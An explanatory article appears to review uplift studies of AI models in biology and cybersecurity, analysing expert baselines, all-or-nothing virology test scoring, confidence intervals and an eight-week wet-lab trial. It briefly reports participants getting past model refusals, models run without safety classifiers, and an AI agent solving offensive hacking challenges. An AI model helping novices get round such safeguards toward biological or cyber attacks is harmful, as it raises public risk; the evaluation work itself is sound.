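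Experts set a higher threshold when they answer only questions in their own speciality. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes an invented report in which microbiologists average 71.2% on questions in their own field and 58.3% on questions in another. Novices using an AI model would have to score about 13 points higher to match the first figure than to match the second.

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work with dangerous microbes, matches questions to experts in this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes tests of an AI model called Beam, says that the experts answered subsets tailored to their own areas of expertise. Beam and the other models answered questions across all the areas. Matching gives a fair picture of what specialists know, but the experts' and models' scores then come from different sets of questions. If some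 areas are harder than others, part of the difference in scores may be due to the questions.

A study can also use an expert baseline without an expert group. Active Site recruited only novices and judged each task against a fixed pass mark. After the trial, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used a model, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task to match what their own staff had achieved with the limited materials provided. To pass that task, a novice then had to perform about as well as the staff.

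### The Virology Capabilities Test

Zhang and colleagues took their virology questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in laboratory work with viruses. The test is a useful case because the expert virologists averaged only 22.2%. Novices who had language models later scored somewhat higher.

Each question has four to ten statements, and the test taker must identify all the true ones. There is no partial credit, so a virologist who judges six of seven statements correctly receives zero, the same as someone who misjudges all seven.

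The virologists had not seen the questions before. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had up to 90 minutes per question, at least three times as long.

The scoring rule lowers the result because an answer counts as correct only if the person judges every statement in the question correctly. If a person judges each statement correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer to a question with n statements is pⁿ. A score of 22.2% therefore corresponds to p = 0.222^(1/n).

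| Statements per question | Chance of full credit by tossing a coin for each statement | Accuracy per statement that gives a score of 22.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 69% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 86% |

A virologist could therefore be right about four statements in five and still score 22%. This illustration assumes that errors are independent, which real errors are not. If the virologists knew some questions thoroughly and were nearly guessing on others, their average accuracy per statement would be lower for the same score. Researchers could settle this by publishing partial scores for experts. Zhang and colleagues used such a measure to compare their two groups of novices, counting how many statements a participant would have to add or remove to reach the correct answer.

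Errors in the answer key would lower the score further. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites evidence that even multiple-choice tests contain mistakes and questions on which specialists disagree. All-or-nothing marking magnifies this problem. If 2% of statements had the wrong label, about 13% of questions with seven statements would contain at least one wrong label, and a person who knew the subject perfectly would get no credit for those questions.

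The test measures whether one person can reach a complete answer in half an hour or less, with no chance to try anything out. In the lab, a virologist with a failing experiment can ask a colleague, run another test or come back to the problem next week. The low score therefore does not mean that virologists are incompetent, or that they would fail at 78% of the problems they meet at work.

The questions are hard for specialists under those conditions, but expertise still helps. Novices without a model scored 5.1%, less than a quarter of the virologists' average, so the test distinguishes trained from untrained people even though both groups get most questions wrong.

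Novices can meet a parity criterion based on this test while failing more than three quarters of the questions. Reaching parity may still be important if the virologists' 22% reflects knowledge that has protected the public. But someone at "expert level" on such a test is about as likely as a virologist to give a flawless answer under time pressure, and isn't necessarily reliable.

### Judging the virology baseline

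A human baseline, like a model's score, can be too low if the study doesn't draw out the best performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that poorly motivated or poorly equipped experts make a model look more dangerous than it is. It recommends giving participants enough time, suitable tools and strong incentives, and choosing the number of experts with a power calculation, which estimates how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. In the paper's invented example report, experts are offered $200 an hour and bonuses of up to $200 for high scores.

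The standard also lists what a report should disclose about its baseline. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard for AI developers, but these requirements make sense for any comparison with experts. The table compares them with what Zhang and colleagues report about the virology baseline in their methods and results.

| What a report should disclose | What Zhang and colleagues give |
|---|---|
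| Number of experts, their qualifications and how they were recruited | They describe them as expert virologists, without the other details |
| A summary score, the reason for choosing it and its uncertainty | A mean of 0.222, with no interval stated beside it |
| Differences between the experts' test and the model's | The same answer format for both |
| Time allowed and resources available | 15 to 30 minutes a question; anything except language models and colleagues |
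| Incentives and time actually spent | Not included |

An earlier paper, which shares several authors with the study by Zhang and colleagues, introduced the test, and readers can look there for the missing details. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks every report that relies on a baseline to include this information, even when it is available elsewhere, because a reader who sees only "0.222" can't judge what it means to exceed it. The most serious omission is the uncertainty in the virologists' score. Novices with models scored 5.5 percentage points higher than the virologists, but without the number of experts or the spread of their scores, nobody can tell whether a different group of virologists would have matched or beaten the novices.

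Incentives could have distorted either group's scores. Most of the participants who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions were staff on hourly pay, with no bonus for performance. The researchers regard this as protection against cheating, but it also gave participants less reason to persist with a difficult question. If the virologists had weak incentives too, E is too low, but the comparison could be off in either direction, depending on which group tried harder.

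Developers' reports are often incomplete too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but they reported many others inconsistently and a few not at all.

### Which expert score should count?

Even in a perfectly documented group of experts, scores vary. Zhang and colleagues compare novices with the experts' mean. They also cite an earlier result from the virology test, in which the leading model outperformed 94% of virologists in their own sub-areas. That is a very different achievement from exceeding the mean.

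A developer that uses the experts' score as a threshold has to say whether it means their mean or their median, because reports don't always distinguish the two. Zhang and colleagues give 31.0% as the experts' score on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, citing the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes 31% as above the experts' median. Both statements may be true if 31% is the mean, because a few very high scores can pull a mean above the median.

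An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Ten experts take an all-or-nothing test and score 8, 10, 14, 16, 18, 20, 24, 28, 36 and 46%. Their median is 19%, their mean is 22%, their 90th percentile is the second-best score, 36%, and their best score is 46%. Novices average 5% without a model and 30% with one, which is above the experts' median and mean but below their 90th percentile and best score.

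A team of experts is a higher baseline than a single expert. Suppose each question has seven statements, and three typical experts vote on each one. If each expert is right 81% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The team then gets all seven statements right on about 49% of questions, more than twice the score of a typical member. A team of five would reach about 68%. Real experts share training and misconceptions, so a real team would gain less, but even a modest improvement in judging single statements raises an all-or-nothing score considerably. The virologists in the actual test could not consult colleagues, so their baseline excludes this gain.

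| Reference level | Expert score | Do novices averaging 30% reach it? | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean expert | 22% | Yes | 147% |
| 90th percentile | 36% | No | 81% |
| Best expert | 46% | No | 61% |
| Team of three | 49% | No | 57% |

The same novices, using the same model, pass the first level and fail the other three. Even the one pass is uncertain, because with only ten experts and such varied scores, a 95% confidence interval for the experts' mean runs from about 13.5% to 30.5%. The novices' average of 30% is just inside that interval, and that average is itself uncertain.

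The higher levels are even less stable. If the best expert had declined to take part, the mean would have fallen by less than 3 points, but the top score would have fallen by 10. The top score also depends on how many experts the researchers test, because each additional expert can raise it but cannot lower it. A developer that used the best expert as its standard could therefore make the threshold harder to reach by recruiting more experts. A high percentile does not rise systematically with the number of experts, but estimating it well takes many more than ten.

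The right level depends on the claim. The mean or median suits a claim that novices now perform like typical specialists. A high percentile makes more sense if the dangerous work is so difficult that only the best specialists could do it. A team score is relevant to attacks by groups. OpenAI's study did not test groups, although OpenAI notes that they carried out some past bioterror attacks. The mean is the most cautious of the four levels in the table, because novices reach it first and the developer has to act sooner. But reaching the mean does not show that novices can do everything the best experts can.

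Novices also differ from one another in ways an average does not show. Zhang and colleagues plot the average for the top half of each group as well as the overall means. Someone planning an attack may not be a typical novice, and a group that averages 30% may include someone who scores above 46%, the best expert's score in the example.

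## What did studies find on written and computer tasks?

Early uplift trials in biology and cybersecurity relied on written and computer tasks because these are easier and safer to set than laboratory work. In 2024, these trials found gains too small to distinguish from chance. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that novices using AI models outscored experts on three of four biology tests.

### The trials of 2024

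OpenAI published its study of GPT-4 in January 2024. Biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage in making a biological threat. A specialist with a doctorate in virology marked the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model, and a second specialist checked the marks. Compared with similar participants who did not use GPT-4, students with the model averaged 0.25 points more for accuracy and experts with it averaged 0.88 points more. For completeness, which measured practical detail, students gained 0.41 points and experts gained 0.82. The experts seem to have gained more, although only they had the version of the model that did not refuse requests.

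None of these differences was statistically significant, partly because OpenAI used a strict threshold. It tested each measure separately for each task and cohort, then applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold by the number of tests to limit the risk of a false positive across all of them. Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts would make 50 tests and lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. It also argues that significance tests are poorly suited to safety testing because they guard against false alarms, while a missed danger may do far more harm.

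The students with GPT-4 reached the expert baseline on two tasks, but this means little because the experts can't have had much of a lead on those tasks. The students gained an average of 0.25 points over five tasks, or 1.25 points in total. Unless their scores fell on other tasks, they were at most 1.25 points behind the experts on the two tasks combined before using the model.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, RAND researchers Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) compared planning with a language model to planning with existing resources. They used a red-team exercise, in which teams play the part of attackers, and concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of a biological attack.

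RAND's exercise had only 15 groups, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Walsh argued against treating either RAND's or OpenAI's findings as conclusive. OpenAI suggested several reasons why its own results looked slightly more worrying than RAND's, including its larger sample, its shorter tasks and the version of GPT-4 that its experts used. RAND's exercise is also less useful for comparing novices with experts, because a team's score doesn't show what any one member could have done alone.

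In the same year, Meta, which makes the Llama models, ran a hacking trial with 62 of its employees (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). Half were experts in offensive security (breaking into systems), and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Everyone spent an hour on a simulated attack without a model, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) adds that participants kept their internet access in the second hour.

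Novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model and saved about nine minutes per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with it and saved less than two minutes per phase. Neither change in the number of phases was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole attack, with or without the model.

Everyone worked without the model first, so practice could explain the novices' improvement. Wan and colleagues list this among their confounders, along with two that might have hidden a benefit from the model. Some participants were short of time in the second hour because they had meetings, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted observers to see the complete output. Randomly choosing which hour included the model would have separated its effect from the effect of practice.

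The trial included all four groups, but Wan and colleagues' written results report only how much each group changed from its own starting point, which doesn't show whether novices with the model matched experts without it. A 22% improvement would have been enough for novices to match the experts only if, without the model, experts completed at most 22% more phases than novices.

### Security trials in 2025 and 2026

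*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reports larger benefits on defensive work. Participants with little direct experience of network data became significantly better at detecting intrusions when they worked with a language model. The researchers say the model enabled "expert-like reasoning". That phrase describes how participants approached the problem and doesn't mean they scored as well as experts.

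The largest recent trial of attack skills found less. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned it from RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly gave AI tools to half of 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. The tools included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of challenges leading to a complete break-in.

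On the easiest chain, AI access raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and more technical participants' by 5. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence that novices gained more as limited, and most of their estimates were statistically insignificant. A rough calculation supports their caution. If each skill level made up half the sample, there were about 39 people in each of the four groups. With completion rates near 50%, the 13-point difference between the two gains would have a 95% margin of error of about 31 points.

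Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people the basic skills or motivation to get started but didn't help equally with every later step. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, while technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These comparisons may be biased because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped weaker novices finish, the successful groups with and without AI were no longer comparable, even though the researchers had assigned access at random.

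Refusals also held people back. Half of the participants with AI had a query refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The models had their safeguards in place during the trial, so they may have given less help than they could have without them.

The trial tested people below the level of expert attackers, so it cannot show whether novices reached expert level. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a Claude model run commands on a computer. With models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had up to eight hours. Their scores are still good evidence about people using 2025 chatbots, but they are a poor guide to what a novice could do with a newer agent.

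Data from a hacking competition suggest that AI may sometimes help skilled users more than less skilled ones. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes how Hack The Box, which hosts hacking challenges, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Experienced teams gained substantially, while less skilled teams had weaker results. This was not a randomised trial, so the teams with agents may have differed from the rest in other ways.

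### Novices, experts and several models

Zhang and colleagues used eight sets of biology tasks. The ten participants without programming tasks answered questions from six of them: the virology and human pathogen tests; the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers standard laboratory techniques; LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills; World Class Biology, which asks for short written answers; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. The 47 participants who could program worked on the other two, a set of three coding tasks and a long virology design task.

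The ten people alternated between working with and without models, starting from a condition set in a shared spreadsheet. They worked next on whichever test had the fewest completed questions. The order of conditions was fixed rather than random, but people could save easier questions for the days without a model only if they could predict which ones were easy. What they learned from a model on one question might also have helped them on a later question without one, which would make the measured benefit too small. For the coding and design tasks, the researchers randomly assigned both the task and access to models.

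Participants with access could use several models together and compare their answers. The models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers added Claude Opus 4 after Anthropic released it about halfway through the study, but only 11% of participants used it. Participants could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, once an hour. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about a third of all messages. The results therefore come from a mix of models from the first half of 2025, and a developer can't attribute the gain to any one of them.

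The table gives the scores stated in the paper's text. A dash means that the text doesn't state a figure.

| Tasks | Novices' time limit | Novices without models (N) | Novices with models (NM) | Experts without models (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours a question | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours a question | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
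| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours a question | – | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | 1.5 hours a question | – | 42.2% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4 hours a question | – | 27.8% | – |
| One coding task, on gene fragments | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long virology design task | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Gap closure is (27.7 − 5.1)/(22.2 − 5.1), or about 132%, on the virology test and (41.3 − 10.4)/(31.0 − 10.4), or 150%, on the human pathogen test. Novices with models therefore scored above the experts' average on both tests.

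Novices with the model scored 7.2 percentage points below experts on molecular biology. Gap closure there would be 78% if unaided novices had answered nothing correctly, and lower if they had answered anything correctly. The exact figure can't be calculated because their score, N, is missing.

The coding result is striking, but only about 15 participants attempted each coding task. If each person either passed or failed, the two scores are consistent with success by seven of nine people with models and one of six without. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4 times in 100. Novices with models also did significantly better on a second coding task, but nobody in either group scored on the third.

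The long virology task was the only one of the eight sets on which novices without models scored higher, though the difference was small and not significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that they had made the task too easy for the control group. They gave everyone a published paper that explained the method behind the task, so participants had to interpret the paper but did not have to find the right literature themselves, which left less for a model to help with.

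### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

Zhang and colleagues' overall figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it multiplies the control group's odds of answering correctly, not the accuracy itself. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 1:19, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, or 18%. The researchers report an adjusted accuracy of just over 17%, and rounding in the 5% can account for the difference.

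The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87. With a control group accuracy of 5%, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 12% to 27% with models, which is more than double the control group's accuracy at the low end and more than five times at the high end.

*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, argues that the multiple is unimpressive given the underlying rates, since people with models still got most answers wrong. This is a fair warning against treating the multiple as a sign of competence, but it doesn't make the improvement small, because the virologists also got most answers wrong on these tests.

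Ranking the results by ratio also gives a different order from ranking them by percentage points. Zhang and colleagues describe the roughly fourfold increase on the human pathogen test as their most extreme case, and that test did have the larger increase in percentage points, 30.9 against 22.6 on the virology test. But their scores show that novices' accuracy rose by a larger ratio on the virology test, 5.4 times, because the control group scored so close to zero.

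### Did the novices outperform the experts?

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models outperformed experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. In their discussion, they make the stronger claim that models often raised novices to "expert or super-expert levels". They write in a web summary that models help novices outperform "even experts". Scale AI, where several of the researchers work, wrote that non-experts with AI had exceeded trained experts on several benchmarks.

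The claim is correct as a description of average scores, but the paper reports no statistical test of the difference between novices who had models and the experts. The 4.16 and its interval come from comparing novices who had models with novices who did not.

A rough test is possible from the published figures. The virology test had 60 questions, with two participants listed for each. If one of the two had models and the other did not, there were 60 answers with models. If two people answered each question in each condition, there were 120. Treating every answer as independent, the standard error of a score p based on n answers is

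√[p(1 − p)/n].

With p = 0.277, the standard error is 5.8 percentage points for 60 answers and 4.1 points for 120. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. The table shows the same calculation for the other two tests, which had 40 questions each.

| Test | Novices with models | Experts | Range if one person with models answered each question | Range if two did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
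| Virology | 27.7% | 22.2% | 16.4% to 39.0% | 19.7% to 35.7% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 31.0% | 26.0% to 56.6% | 30.5% to 52.1% |
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 32.5% | 11.8% to 38.8% | 15.8% to 34.8% |

All six ranges include the experts' score, so the novices' lead in virology and pathogens and the experts' lead in molecular biology could each be due to chance. The human pathogen result is the closest to a clear lead for the novices, since the experts' 31.0% is barely inside the narrower range.

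The narrower ranges are probably more accurate. No number of correct answers out of 60 or 120 gives exactly 27.7%, but 33 out of 119 does, and 33 out of 80 would give the pathogen score. This suggests that two people with models answered nearly every question. With 119 answers, the novices' 33 correct would be only about seven more than the 26 or so needed to match the experts' score.

These calculations still understate the uncertainty, because the answers were not independent. The same ten people supplied all of them, and someone who is good at working with models will tend to do well on many questions. Statisticians adjust for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ measures how similar one person's answers are. If ρ is 0.1, a modest value chosen for illustration, and the ten people gave 120 answers, then m is 12, the variance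 roughly doubles, and the virology range widens to between 16.1% and 39.3%. With 60 answers, the range is 13.8% to 41.6%.

These ranges leave out the margin of error in the experts' average. Even if that average were exact, distinguishing a 5.5-point lead from chance would take about 250 independent answers.

The scores support a claim that novices with models performed at around the experts' level on this test, but they don't establish that either group was better. The best single estimate of the novices' average virology score is still 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for the experts. The range around that estimate extends well above 22.2%, so the novices' true average could be far ahead of the experts'.

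### More time for the novices

The time limits also favoured the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each question on the three tests in the table, while the experts had 15 to 30. On the virology test, the experts needed only another 5.5 percentage points to match the novices, or about one more correct answer in every 18 questions. Some virologists would surely have got one more right with another hour to read papers and check their reasoning. On the human pathogen test, the experts needed about one more correct answer in every ten.

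The best evidence against this explanation comes from the control group. Novices without models had the same 90 minutes, and Zhang and colleagues say that their scores hardly changed over that time. Extra time alone did not let untrained people answer these questions. But it may help a virologist, who can recognise and understand a relevant paper, more than a film graduate who can do neither. The control group's results therefore can't show how much extra time would have helped the experts.

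The researchers had participants submit their best answer so far every 30 minutes, which could allow a fairer comparison. Experts' scores could be compared with the scores of novices with models at 30 minutes instead of their final scores. The conditions would be closer but still not the same, because someone who expects to have 90 minutes may spend the first 30 gathering information and submit a careless guess.

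The unequal time limits don't matter for some purposes, since a person planning an attack can spend all day on one problem. The study supports reasonably well the claim that a patient novice with models can answer about as many questions as a virologist can in half an hour. But that claim is narrower than saying the novice has reached the virologist's level, which leaves out the difference in time.

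The two groups' scores were also collected separately. Both groups used the same answer format, but Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the experts' average covers the same 60 virology questions and 40 pathogen questions that the novices answered. If it covers a larger set, part of the difference in scores could come from which questions each group answered.

### The researchers' own limitations

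Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several problems, most of which concern the comparison between novices with and without models. Participants knew which group they were in, since there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot, and people who expect to do better may try harder. The researchers recorded all use of models on their own platform but could not rule out that some of the control group used models elsewhere. Such cheating would have raised the control group's scores and made the models look less helpful.

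A few participants found questions from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam posted in full online. The researchers ended the Humanity's Last Exam test early and asked participants not to look at the answers. This leaves some doubt about both scores. The Humanity's Last Exam sample was also tiny, with 18 questions and one participant listed for each. Its score of 27.8% matches five correct answers.

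On the long virology task, the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for human participants. They marked participants' work on that part against seven criteria but used ten for the models. Some models also refused to do the task, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. These problems make comparisons between people and models on that task unreliable, but they affected both groups of novices alike.

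The researchers also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. A language model read the participants' written reflections and labelled those that mentioned struggling with refusals, so the figure includes anyone who had trouble but did not write about it. It therefore doesn't support the abstract's statement that most participants "reported little difficulty". Still, the high scores suggest that refusals did not prevent novices from getting a great deal of help.

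### The gain over novices without models

Doubts about the expert comparison don't affect the study's main finding, that novices scored higher with models than without. On the virology test, the gain was 22.6 percentage points. The rough 95% range for that gain is 10 to 35 points with 60 answers in each condition, and 14 to 32 with 120. On the pathogen test, the gain was 30.9 points, with a range of 13 to 49 even with the smaller number of answers. The same ten people worked with and without models, under the same time limits.

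Although it is uncertain whether the novices passed the experts, the data support a firm conclusion about how much they improved. Even if their true virology score with models was only 13.8%, the lowest figure in the calculations above, they would have covered about half the distance from the unaided novices' 5.1% to the experts' 22.2%, taking those two scores as exact. A developer could act on this result with some confidence under a rule based on relative uplift, but under a parity criterion would know only that the novices were close to the threshold, not whether they had passed it.

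Novices with models gave many more correct answers, but often could not tell which of their answers were correct. They were more confident throughout than the control group, and at most levels of confidence they were also more accurate. But when they said they were completely certain, their accuracy averaged only about 45%, compared with about 35% for people without models.

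## Does expert-level performance on paper carry over to the laboratory?

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices using models from the first half of 2025 scored about as well as expert virologists. The test consists of written questions about laboratory work and has no practical part. In the summer of 2025, Active Site gave models of the same generation to novices in a working laboratory, and the benefit was much smaller, if there was one. Differences in training don't explain the gap, since the laboratory participants as a group had more scientific training than the novices who took the written test.

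### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 novices to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three formed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that cannot copy itself. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring genetic material.

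Participants had safety training but no lessons in technique. They received a goal for each task and had to work out the method, equipment and materials. They could try as often as they liked. Active Site blocked AI tools for the control group and stopped both groups from asking other people for help. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so safeguards are unlikely to explain the result.

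Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who tested their samples did not. Everyone submitted samples under a code. Two couriers, who had no part in the assessment, mixed the samples from both groups before handing them over.

| Task | Success with models | Success with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
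| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The preregistered main measure was completion of all three core tasks. Four people with models and five people without them completed all three. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

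The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher with models. A rough 95% range for that difference is −2 to 29 points, which narrowly includes zero. Among the 128 people with near-complete attendance, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. Leaving out people who dropped out can bias a randomised comparison, but almost equal numbers were left out, 13 with models and 12 without. A more serious concern is that this was one of many comparisons in the paper, some of which will look significant by chance. The group with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

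Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. At 21 of the steps, more people with models succeeded than people without them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the steps are sequential and anyone who reaches a late step also counts towards all the earlier ones. Still, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

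The researchers also fitted a statistical model that pools the five tasks, so that results on one inform the estimates for the others. They estimate that people with AI succeed 1.42 times as often as those without it on a "typical" task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that interval. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

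The pooled analysis estimates a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio for the same outcome was 0.79. It gives little weight to the core completions because there were so few. One more success in the group with models would have made the rates practically equal. Pooling is a reasonable response, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a clear result on the registered measure would have been.

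### Too few successes to compare

The trial had low statistical power, which is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people in each group, enough for 90% power if 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models completed the core sequence. At those rates, about 14 people in the control group and 31 in the group with models would have completed it, but only five and four did.

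Because so few people in the control group succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. If the pooled estimate for the core sequence is right, and models raise completion from 6.6% to 8.7%, a trial would need roughly 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

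Active Site explains the low numbers by noting that a person's chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each one. That is true only if success on one task is unrelated to success on another, and here it was related. In the control group, about 9 people produced the virus and 14 assembled the DNA. People had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt the virus, so anyone who both produced the virus and assembled the DNA had completed the core sequence. If success on those two tasks had been unrelated, about two people would have done both, but five did. In the group with models, the same calculation also predicts about two, and four did. A few able participants in each group account for the headline result, and they were assigned to their groups at random.

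Others shared the planners' optimism. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Forecasters | Median forecast with the internet alone | Median forecast with models |
|---|---|---|
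| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, although the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain. The virologists overestimated untrained people the most, and their median for the control group was more than four times the actual rate. But their two medians imply a ratio of only 1.33, almost exactly the pooled estimate for the core sequence. They seem to have misjudged how hard the work is for a beginner more than how much a model adds.

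### What a group of experts would have added

The trial compared novices only with other novices, so it lacks the expert score, E, needed to apply a parity criterion or calculate gap closure.

The meaning of these results depends on how well experts would score. Suppose models raise core completion from 6.6% to 8.7%, as the pooled estimate implies. The table adds three invented completion rates for experts working under the same conditions.

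| Experts who complete the core sequence | Gap closure | What the novices' low scores would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | The work is feasible in the time, and novices are far from expert level |
| 30% | 9% | The conditions are hard for everyone, but training still helps a great deal |
| 10% | 62% | The schedule or the set-up stops almost everyone, trained or not |

The outcome in the third row is plausible. Participants had no written methods, had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and had eight weeks for everything. Hong and colleagues say that expert consultation and pilot testing had made the tasks seem easier for novices than they were. Having a group of experts do the same tasks could also have shown early on that the original pass mark for virus production was too high. The researchers lowered it only after the trial.

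This check wouldn't need many people. If nine out of ten experts completed the core sequence, a 95% confidence interval for their success rate would start at about 55%, enough to show that the work was feasible. The experts would have to start from the same goals and the same stock list, and the same blinded scientists would have to test their samples. Experts could stop once they finished, so most would probably need far fewer than 39 sessions. Measuring gap closure precisely would take a larger group.

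A group of experts with models would have tested Hong and colleagues' suggestion that trained people get more from a model because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. If so, a model could widen the gap between novices and experts in the laboratory even while novices catch up with unaided experts on paper. Active Site has since proposed extending its method to people at other skill levels, such as PhD students. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published reflections by one of the trial's authors, who expects studies of expert teams to be much harder. Experts are harder to recruit, and success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

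The trial was also easier than real work in some respects. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and let participants do each task separately, so they did not have to carry their own product from one stage to the next. Completing all three core tasks would therefore not show that a novice could set up a laboratory and carry out a whole project.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

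The obvious explanation for the small benefit is that laboratory work depends on skills a chatbot can't teach. Some of the trial's data fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that people wanted to see how to do things. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to see them as less useful, while participants without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

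Hong and colleagues report that models often recommended the wrong materials in the DNA task. People with models made their first requests sooner than the control group but were no more likely to request the right materials.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a closer look at that task. They used participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to find out where people had gone wrong. Before doing anything by hand, each participant had to choose the right materials from a supplied set and a suitable method for combining them. A model ought to be good at making these choices, since the work is suited to a computer.

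In the original analysis, 56 people with AI models counted as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several items, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. They reclassified each participant by the materials used in that person's last attempt.

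| Participants with models, DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Chose the wrong materials | 27 |
| Chose the right materials but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people reached the hands-on stage with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them (41%) succeeded, about twice the rate the original figures implied. On this count, more people failed because of a bad plan (31) than failed with a good one (17).

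This makes it much harder to attribute all the failures to poor manual skill. But 41% is a best case, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge in writing that success "could be as high as" that. People who ended up with a workable plan may have been more careful or more able than the rest, and may also have had better manual skills. If so, fewer than 41% of the others would have succeeded even with the right plan.

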